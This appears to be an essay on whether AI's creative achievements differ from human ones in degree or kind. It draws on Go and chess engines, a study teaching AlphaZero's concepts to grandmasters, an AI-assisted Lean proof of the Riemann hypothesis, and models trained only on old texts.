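In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in playing style. They measured how strongly the fates of separate groups and contested areas depend on one another. To do this, they added random stones to a position and recorded which of KataGo's forecasts shifted together. In a position with a high score, one move can affect many parts of the board. From 1980 to 2026, professional games came to score higher and became more like the engines' games. Greater skill alone would not explain the rise, because stronger players generally have lower scores than weaker ones.

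The increase began around 2008, however, when programs still needed a head start against professionals, so stronger machines cannot have caused all of it. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above the earlier level. People have taken up a more complicated way of playing, but they don't handle it as well as the machines do. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human errors increase through the late middle of a game, whereas the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

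A match in July 2026 gives an idea of the remaining gap between humans and Go programs. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but with a head start of two stones, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. In the second game he followed a type of opening sequence that AI had introduced, playing more than 50 moves without error. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, who thinks that winning even with three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from machines. Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

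Learning from the same few programs may also make players more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work that found players converging on fewer patterns. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can all change how they play in the same ways.

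### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A professional who studies with an engine sees its moves and has to guess the ideas behind them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the ideas themselves. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers v, and proceeded in four steps:

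1. They collected chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same point in a chosen and a rejected line, they required v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every point, so that the concept was at least as present in the chosen line. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most entries at zero and the concept simple.
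3. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on others. This filter for teachability removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived.

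In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
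| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score went from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves Black's king weaker, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this way of combining them was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept called one such plan useful but "not natural", and went from solving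 none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and four participants are too few to show much more than that. They acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts themselves. The researchers ran that comparison only with the weaker program, which learned much more from the concept's own examples than from random positions.

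### Beyond reach, but partly teachable

Go and chess almost completely support the view that the difference is one of degree. People and programs play the same game and can be measured on the same scale, and the best human Go player needs a head start of about 18 points to compete. The programs' superiority is uneven, though, since strong Go programs have lost to odd strategies that exploit their blind spots. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the grandmaster study, acknowledges such weaknesses.

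The reach reading is harder to judge, partly because anyone can physically play AlphaGo's move 37. The hard part is knowing to play it, and choosing moves that well for a whole game. No living player can do this unaided, if Shin Jin-seo is right. But he and Lee each played alone against a clock, and the reading also covers what groups could do with plenty of time. Professional Go before 2016 is closer to a fair test. Thousands of skilled people with strong incentives to improve made little progress in 66 years, by KataGo's scoring, and then improved quickly once they could learn from machines. This suggests that they had been far from any natural limit and were unlikely to get much closer soon on their own, though it doesn't show that they never would have.

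The grandmaster study is mild evidence against the comprehension reading. World champions learned some of the program's concepts from a few dozen examples. They still missed about half of the later puzzles, but they had studied only briefly, and the reading would need them to fail after long and patient teaching. However, the researchers had picked concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the results are little evidence about the concepts they discarded. The researchers also admit that it is unclear exactly what positions sharing a concept have in common. The grandmasters may have acquired a feel for the right move without being able to explain it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that some newer models can justify their moves in English, which may help with this problem.

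Some superhuman moves may also teach no general idea. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value for people, because the advantage it shows depends on playing a precise sequence of best moves. A player could follow every move of such a line and see that it wins without learning an idea to use in another game.

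All this novelty is exploratory in Boden's sense, if the rules in question are those of the game. AlphaGo and AlphaZero broke conventions that people had taken for good sense, such as keeping the queen in chess and staying off the fifth line in Go. In that respect they changed the human tradition much as the cubists changed painting. Unlike the cubists, though, AlphaZero had never learned the conventions it broke. It also could not alter the board, the pieces or the definition of winning. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether an AI could invent a game like Go. Self-play works because every match ends with a result that determines which choices to reinforce. That result doesn't show whether the game itself is good or dull, so an AI inventing games would need another way to judge them.

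## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has a standard of success almost as clear as winning at Go. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, so people can know a proof is correct before anyone understands it. The check does not show whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the proof explains anything. Both questions became pressing in autumn 2026, when AI helped solve hundreds of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous in mathematics.

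### Two problems of Erdős

Two earlier results of 2026 are easier to judge because they are much shorter. Both answer questions asked by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member a contributes 1/(a log a) to a total. The conjecture was that this total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the smallest member grows. A language model proved it using an approach whose first step people had missed.

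The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026 AI disproved the conjecture, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Within a week, people were reusing the technique behind the counterexample.

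In both cases people had overlooked an idea that they could follow once they saw it. Experts who learn a subject from the same books tend to try the same approaches first, so a good approach can go untried for decades even if it isn't especially hard. Move 37 in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol also broke a habit that experts shared. A machine without such habits has an advantage, but that isn't evidence that its ideas are beyond human reach.

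### What the hypothesis states

Primes are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula overestimates this count by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … The variable s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point. The error is determined by the function's zeros, the values of s where it equals zero. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and the wave grows like x^β, where β is the real part of the zero. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood zeros that hardly affect the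 error, all zeros have β exactly equal to 1/2 and so lie on one vertical line.

If the hypothesis is true, the error never gets much larger than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. A single zero with a real part of 0.7 would eventually produce errors larger than any given multiple of √x. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same statement about a family of related functions, which describe the primes in particular sequences, such as those ending in 7. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that one or the other is true.

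### A search that began with 650 failures

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown over several decades that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. (Even 100 percent would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros, and exceptions can be too rare to affect the percentage.)

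The search started when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on assigned tasks. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. When Claude had a result, it assigned subagents to look for counterexamples, to prove the result again from scratch, and to search 54 papers in case someone had already found it.

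Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows one subagent through three and a half hours of this work. The coordinating Claude had told it to develop a particular way of limiting the zeros off the line. The subagent found that this did not work, then used the same mathematical object the other way around and got a result by a route its instructions had not suggested.

The final argument combines two recent lines of research with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude put information about the zeros into a quadratic form, a generalisation of expressions such as x² − y². Zeros on the line produce positive parts of the form, and zeros off it produce negative parts. Claude then bounded the count with an inequality that needs only overall totals, which number theorists can calculate from the primes. In a simple inequality of this type, if a list of numbers has a positive sum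 S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. For example, if the sum is 10 and the squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive.

This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, because it joins existing results. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

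### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

On October 6 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they could lie. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised version for the functions described above. He had found the proof with Claude.

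Few people expected a proof so soon. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted one in about 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, had said 35 days earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a date.

Alpöge supplied the starting analogy. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method for such problems limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then N is at most d/m, so more repetition gives a tighter limit. Calculus can be used to arrange the repetition,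 because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. But whole numbers do not have derivatives, so the method does not carry over directly.

As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, operations that convert one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain supplies a little of the missing repetition. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested making the chain about √X lifts long for a sum over the primes up to X, which is about a million lifts when X is a trillion.

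Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a conflict between divisibility and size as one of the proof's central ideas. For example, any nonzero whole number divisible by 7^10 is at least 282,475,249 in size. If a separate argument shows that a number divisible by 7^10 is smaller than that, the number must be zero. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this conflict to get an estimate close to √x.

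*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the whole argument into three stages:

1. The chains of theta lifts, with other tools from number theory, show that certain combinations of sums over primes stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout long stretches of numbers. Here ε can be as small as desired, and the stretches can start as far out as desired.
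2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in those stretches that is incompatible with this limit. So no such zero exists.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line. Since there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, where Claude also contributed most. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* mentions a footnote in which Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and his description of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". In August a non-mathematician had needed only to encourage the model, but the Riemann proof depended more on a specialist who had thought about the problem since he was a student. It is therefore less clear evidence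 of what Claude could do alone.

### Checking and shortening 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version in ordinary mathematical language. A small program called a kernel checks such a proof, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Kernels can have bugs, but programmers have written several in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to appear in more than one.

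The proof is correct. Lean can check its logic but not whether the statement at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, covers both. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where specialists had already examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several kernels accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. In a separate check, Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

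One kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to the log that Sutherland (2026) published in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages without citing a source. At ten minutes a page, which is fast for research mathematics, a person would need 10,000 hours to read 60,000 pages, or about five years of full-time work.

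Most of that length was unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed. On November 25 Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the shorter version also passed all his checks, including verification by six kernels.

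So the length of the first version is weak evidence of how complicated the underlying idea is. A program that can easily write millions of lines doesn't need to find a shorter proof, and Alpöge had been in a hurry. The 76,000 lines are a better guide, but still only an upper limit on the idea's complexity, since five days is not long to simplify a proof.

### New theory or a new combination

Mathematicians want a proof to do more than show that a statement is true. They also build theory, which means creating new concepts and frameworks that show why results hold. Hindustan Times gives the example of a calculator that could not subtract three from two until somebody developed the concept of negative numbers. Many researchers had assumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new theory, so the question is whether Claude and Alpöge created any.

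Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, is the most impressed. He had found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, ones that people had toyed with but not put together. His first impression is that the proof of the full hypothesis uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a deep conceptual advance and how much relies on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

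Keating's remark does not settle much, because ingredients can differ from those of an earlier proof and still be old. Theta lifts and the other main tools that Naskręcki lists for the first stage are not new. Stepanov's method dates from 1969. The proof may be new in using an enormously long chain of lifts to replace the repeated zeros that whole numbers lack. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that solving the problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The proof seems to fit the second description better.

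In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. He used about 30,000 highly cited papers to divide mathematics into 35 fields. He then assigned each step of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, to a field based on the names of the files and results. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others. It also has the largest share of links between fields. When one of its steps uses another, the two belong to different fields 29 percent of the time.

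Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the whole map. File names are a crude guide to what a step is about, and five proofs are too few to compare humans with machines in general. A long machine-written proof may also pass through fields it does not need. Still, the result agrees with what specialists say. Maynard remarked that the proof "seems to be using an awful lot of mathematics", and Alpöge wrote that there was far more in it than he had imagined as a student.

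Zador thinks Claude's approach resembles the brute force that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

The part about breadth is convincing, but "brute force" is misleading. No computer could find a 76,000-line proof by trying everything. In August Claude tried 650 ideas before it changed its approach, many more than a person would try in a few days but a tiny fraction of the possible arguments. A system that succeeds after so few attempts must be good at choosing what to try, so AlphaGo is a closer comparison than Deep Blue. And in November a person had already chosen the general direction.

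On current evidence, the proof is an extraordinarily wide combination of known mathematics, with one idea that might turn into a theory. Its use elsewhere will help show whether it does. According to Root.cz, an organisation called Axiom Math announced on November 29 that it had extended the method to a further family of zeta functions. The formal version takes three outside results as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that these match the published theorems. If the extension holds up, the method was already useful for something else after nine days. This would count against Tao's remark, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the approach, which he compared to strip-mining.

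The proof strongly supports the degree reading, at least for finding proofs. Generations of very able people had worked on the problem, and an AI working with one specialist solved it in about six weeks. It is less clear how far this extends. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. *Understanding AI* suggests the ability may not extend much beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Either way, success where a computer can check the answer is weak evidence about AI's ability to write novels, for which nothing like Lean exists.

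The 167 years without a proof are not enough to establish the reach reading, and it is too late to withhold the machine's answer and see whether other teams find one. Alessandro Maria Masullo has made the one rival attempt, a draft proof of more than 900 pages that he wrote without AI over more than a decade. He says it has a number of problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, the hypothesis was within the reach of a single person, but his failure would not show that it was beyond human reach.

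### Whether people can understand it

De Toffoli and Duede deny that the result is a proof. They hold that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, made a similar complaint, saying that the release does not answer the question "why?" (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). But whether an argument is a proof in this sense depends on who has managed to explain it so far, so the same argument could fail to be a proof in November and become one the following year without any change to its steps.

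The comprehension reading requires a more lasting failure to understand than this. By early December, people had had only two weeks with the proof and nobody to teach it to them. The one human author had not mastered the argument, and he had published it in a form poorly suited to explaining it. Experts would probably have failed to understand many human proofs under those conditions. Human proofs can also be very long. The classification of finite simple groups, which about a hundred mathematicians proved over several decades, takes up tens of thousands of pages in hundreds of articles.

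Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects the Riemann proof to become readable. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, a Japanese summary of a WIRED article, describes much of the proof as contrary to human intuition. It quotes Saha, who distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it. But he thinks mathematicians working together could shorten this proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

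They had already come quite close. By the end of November, according to Root.cz, there were two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and one by Naskręcki of 1,155. At ten minutes a page, Naskręcki's would take about five weeks of full-time reading instead of five years. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has yet independently reviewed either account in full. AI's ability to help explain its own discoveries is good news for anyone who thinks, like Deutsch, that people can in principle understand any explanation, but an unchecked account may read well and still be wrong.

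Shorter guides to the proof show which parts remain difficult. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives an even shorter derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's simplification, but it does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound.

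Both guides explain how to get from a strong estimate about primes to the hypothesis, but neither fully explains why the estimate holds. Alpöge says Claude understood this part better than he did. Zador suggests that a theory too big for a human head may work well without ever feeling like understanding, and the estimate could be an example. It could also have a ten-page explanation that becomes available once somebody finds the right concept. If specialists still cannot say why the estimate holds after years of work with AI systems as teachers, the comprehension reading will have its first serious example in mathematics.

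## Could a model trained on old texts discover relativity?

The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, so mathematicians know what a proof must show. Albert Einstein had no such target when he began to rethink gravity in 1907. He had to decide that Newton's very successful theory needed replacing, and then find principles for a new one. To test whether AI can do this sort of work, several researchers have trained models only on texts written before a discovery. The models have failed so far, but they are so weak in general that their failure is little evidence about stronger models.

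### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version of the test. In IISc's *Fireside Chat*, the transcript of a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he suggests training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He proposed this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he predicted AGI within five to eight years at a summit in New Delhi, but added that current systems do not generate hypotheses of this calibre.

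A year earlier, *The Einstein Test* (2025) had proposed reproducing famous discoveries as a test of superintelligence. In a fuller procedure published in May 2026, an expert committee picks a breakthrough without telling the system's builders in advance which one, and supplies the knowledge that existed before it. The testers then present the unsolved problems of the time, without hinting at which facts later turned out to matter. The system may ask for experiments, and a human team provides the results if the equipment of the period could have produced them. To pass, the system must reach a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

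In Boden's terms, this is a test of transformational creativity. Newton's physics treats gravity as a force between bodies, and space and time as a fixed background. In general relativity, matter and energy curve space and time, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path available. Nobody could reach that theory by exploring within Newton's rules. Einstein borrowed the mathematics of curved spaces, so the achievement was partly combinational too.

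Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it looks. In 1907 Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He concluded that, within a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Physicists call this the equivalence principle, and Einstein built general relativity on it. He published the idea the same year, so the model could learn it from its training texts. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a machine could come up with the idea itself.

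### Models of 1900 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. He then described to it observations that had puzzled physicists, to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in Nature, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets, or quanta.

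That answer is easy to overinterpret, because Newton had already described light as a stream of particles and a model could find something similar in old books. Einstein's proposal was also more specific than a remark about pulses, which predicts very little by itself. He gave each packet of light an energy E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. This relation explains why faint violet light can release electrons from a metal when bright red light cannot.

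For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment. A physicist in a closed elevator, accelerating through empty space, sees dropped objects fall to the floor just as they would on Earth. This nearly reveals the equivalence principle, yet the model still failed most of the time. According to Zhang, it produced plausible language about physics but was mostly imitating phrases from its historical texts, with little grasp of how the phenomena were related.

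In *GPT-1905*, Hla, writing as mhla, describes another model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its texts run up to 1905, just before special relativity, so they cover Max Planck's early work but not the photon. They include more of the clues that Einstein had, so this model is better suited to the question about light.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was 15 years old by then. The paper suggests testing it on later work instead, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers.

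In a more modest first experiment, they showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. In one task, talkie was given the code for a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the code to reverse it. It did so by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, although the models slowly improved with size.

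Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor to talkie in the summer that would be comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. But in September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its type.

### Leaks and weak models

If a historical-cutoff model produced relativity, researchers would first need to check whether the theory was in its training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information gets into the training data through misdated files and through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. One preface that mentioned curved space-time could spoil a test of whether a model can discover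 general relativity.

Even transcribing the books is risky. Modern AI systems read scanned pages more accurately than older software, but they sometimes insert modern facts. The older software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from the resulting text as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raises this to 70 percent.

Modern influence can also leak in when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues began this training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but later used a current Claude model to judge the answers. After this training, one version of talkie wrote in the style of online lists. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter with TypewriterLM, their model in *A Language Model from 1913*. They allowed a training answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 source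 passage or from a short list of grammatical words.

Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 avoids this work, but Yakura and colleagues point out that the instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge. The model could use what it knows without mentioning anything obviously modern.

A model's failure to discover relativity is no easier to interpret than a success. Luo and colleagues compared several models on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

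| Model | Training texts end | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the historical models, because the questions use modern language and concepts. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text and found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap in performance between the two models. But Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model that cannot do school science will not reinvent physics even if language models can make creative leaps, so its failure to do so does not help settle whether they can.

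Larger models would help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far less capable than the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The existing collections are also mainly in English, while Einstein published his work on relativity in German. In the TypewriterLM collection, the papers of the Royal Society make up 0.13 percent of the text, although many of the books are also about science. Nobody can yet run the test on a model that is good at physics but has not been trained on relativity.

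### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model would fail even if it were much more capable. His argument in *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses three kinds of inference described by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Metal rails, for example, expand when they get hot. Someone who knows this and sees a rail heating up can deduce that it will get longer. Someone who measures hundreds of hot rails can infer the general rule by induction. Someone who finds a buckled rail may guess that it got hot, which is abduction, an inference from a surprising result to something that would explain it. Abduction can also introduce a rule that nobody had thought of.

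Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because there was hardly any evidence to generalise from. Newton's laws fitted nearly all the observations. The one known exception was the orbit of Mercury, which turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. The decisive evidence, including the bending of starlight by the sun, came after the theory.

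Einstein could not have deduced his principles either, since they were the premises from which he deduced everything else. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction. In his view, language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but their structure makes them incapable of abduction. Einstein imagined what a person in a falling or accelerating room would experience, whereas a language model has only words about falling. Zahavy therefore expects progress from "world models", AI systems that simulate an environment in which an agent can intervene.

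The argument is also directed against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose theory of 2008 treats creativity as data compression. According to Schmidhuber, a discovery lets an observer describe the same observations with a shorter program, and the pleasure of discovery depends on how quickly the description is getting shorter. One common way to make this precise is to minimise a sum:

length of the theory + length of the data that the theory leaves unexplained.

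Before 1915 the second term was already tiny for Newton's theory. Adding the planet Vulcan would lengthen the first term by only a few numbers, for its mass and orbit, while adding curved space-time would lengthen it by a whole branch of mathematics. A machine that minimised the sum would probably have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan. That would have been reasonable, because the same kind of guess had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846.

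### How much of the argument survives

Zahavy anticipates the reply that Einstein was compressing theories rather than observations. In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass mᵢ measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Since mᵢa = m_g g, all bodies fall at the same rate only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had shown that they are, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why. In general relativity, the equality follows from the theory's principles, so it no longer has to be stated as a separate assumption.

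Zahavy answers that this simplicity became visible only afterwards. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein then spent two years on ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning. A machine that accepted only immediate simplifications would never have pursued them.

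But a compressor could look further ahead than that, as AlphaGo's search did when it chose move 37. AlphaGo had a reliable way to judge where a line of play was leading, though, and Einstein had nothing as reliable. Compression therefore gives a good account of why general relativity is worth having but doesn't explain how anyone would find it.

The anomaly in Mercury's orbit also helped Einstein choose between theories, though it had not started his search. By the summer of 1915 he knew that his draft theory got the orbit wrong, and in November his new equations got it right.

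Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly notice that Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, since this resembles finding a bug in a program. He also thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity and find mistakes like the one Einstein made in 1913. If he is right, a model with a 1911 cutoff might pass Hassabis's test without making the jump to the equivalence principle itself, because it could read the principle in Einstein's own paper.

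The weakest step in Zahavy's argument is the one from abduction to bodily experience. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that induction and deduction do not explain general relativity, and they make the same point about the Dirac equation and the Higgs mechanism. Dirac's equation describes the electron in a way that respects both quantum mechanics and special relativity, and nobody has a physical feeling for that. Physicists can evidently make such leaps by working with symmetry and other abstract principles. Zahavy also allows that in mathematics an abstract landscape may take the place of the physical world, so it is unclear why a system trained on mathematics and physics texts could never have anything suitable to work with.

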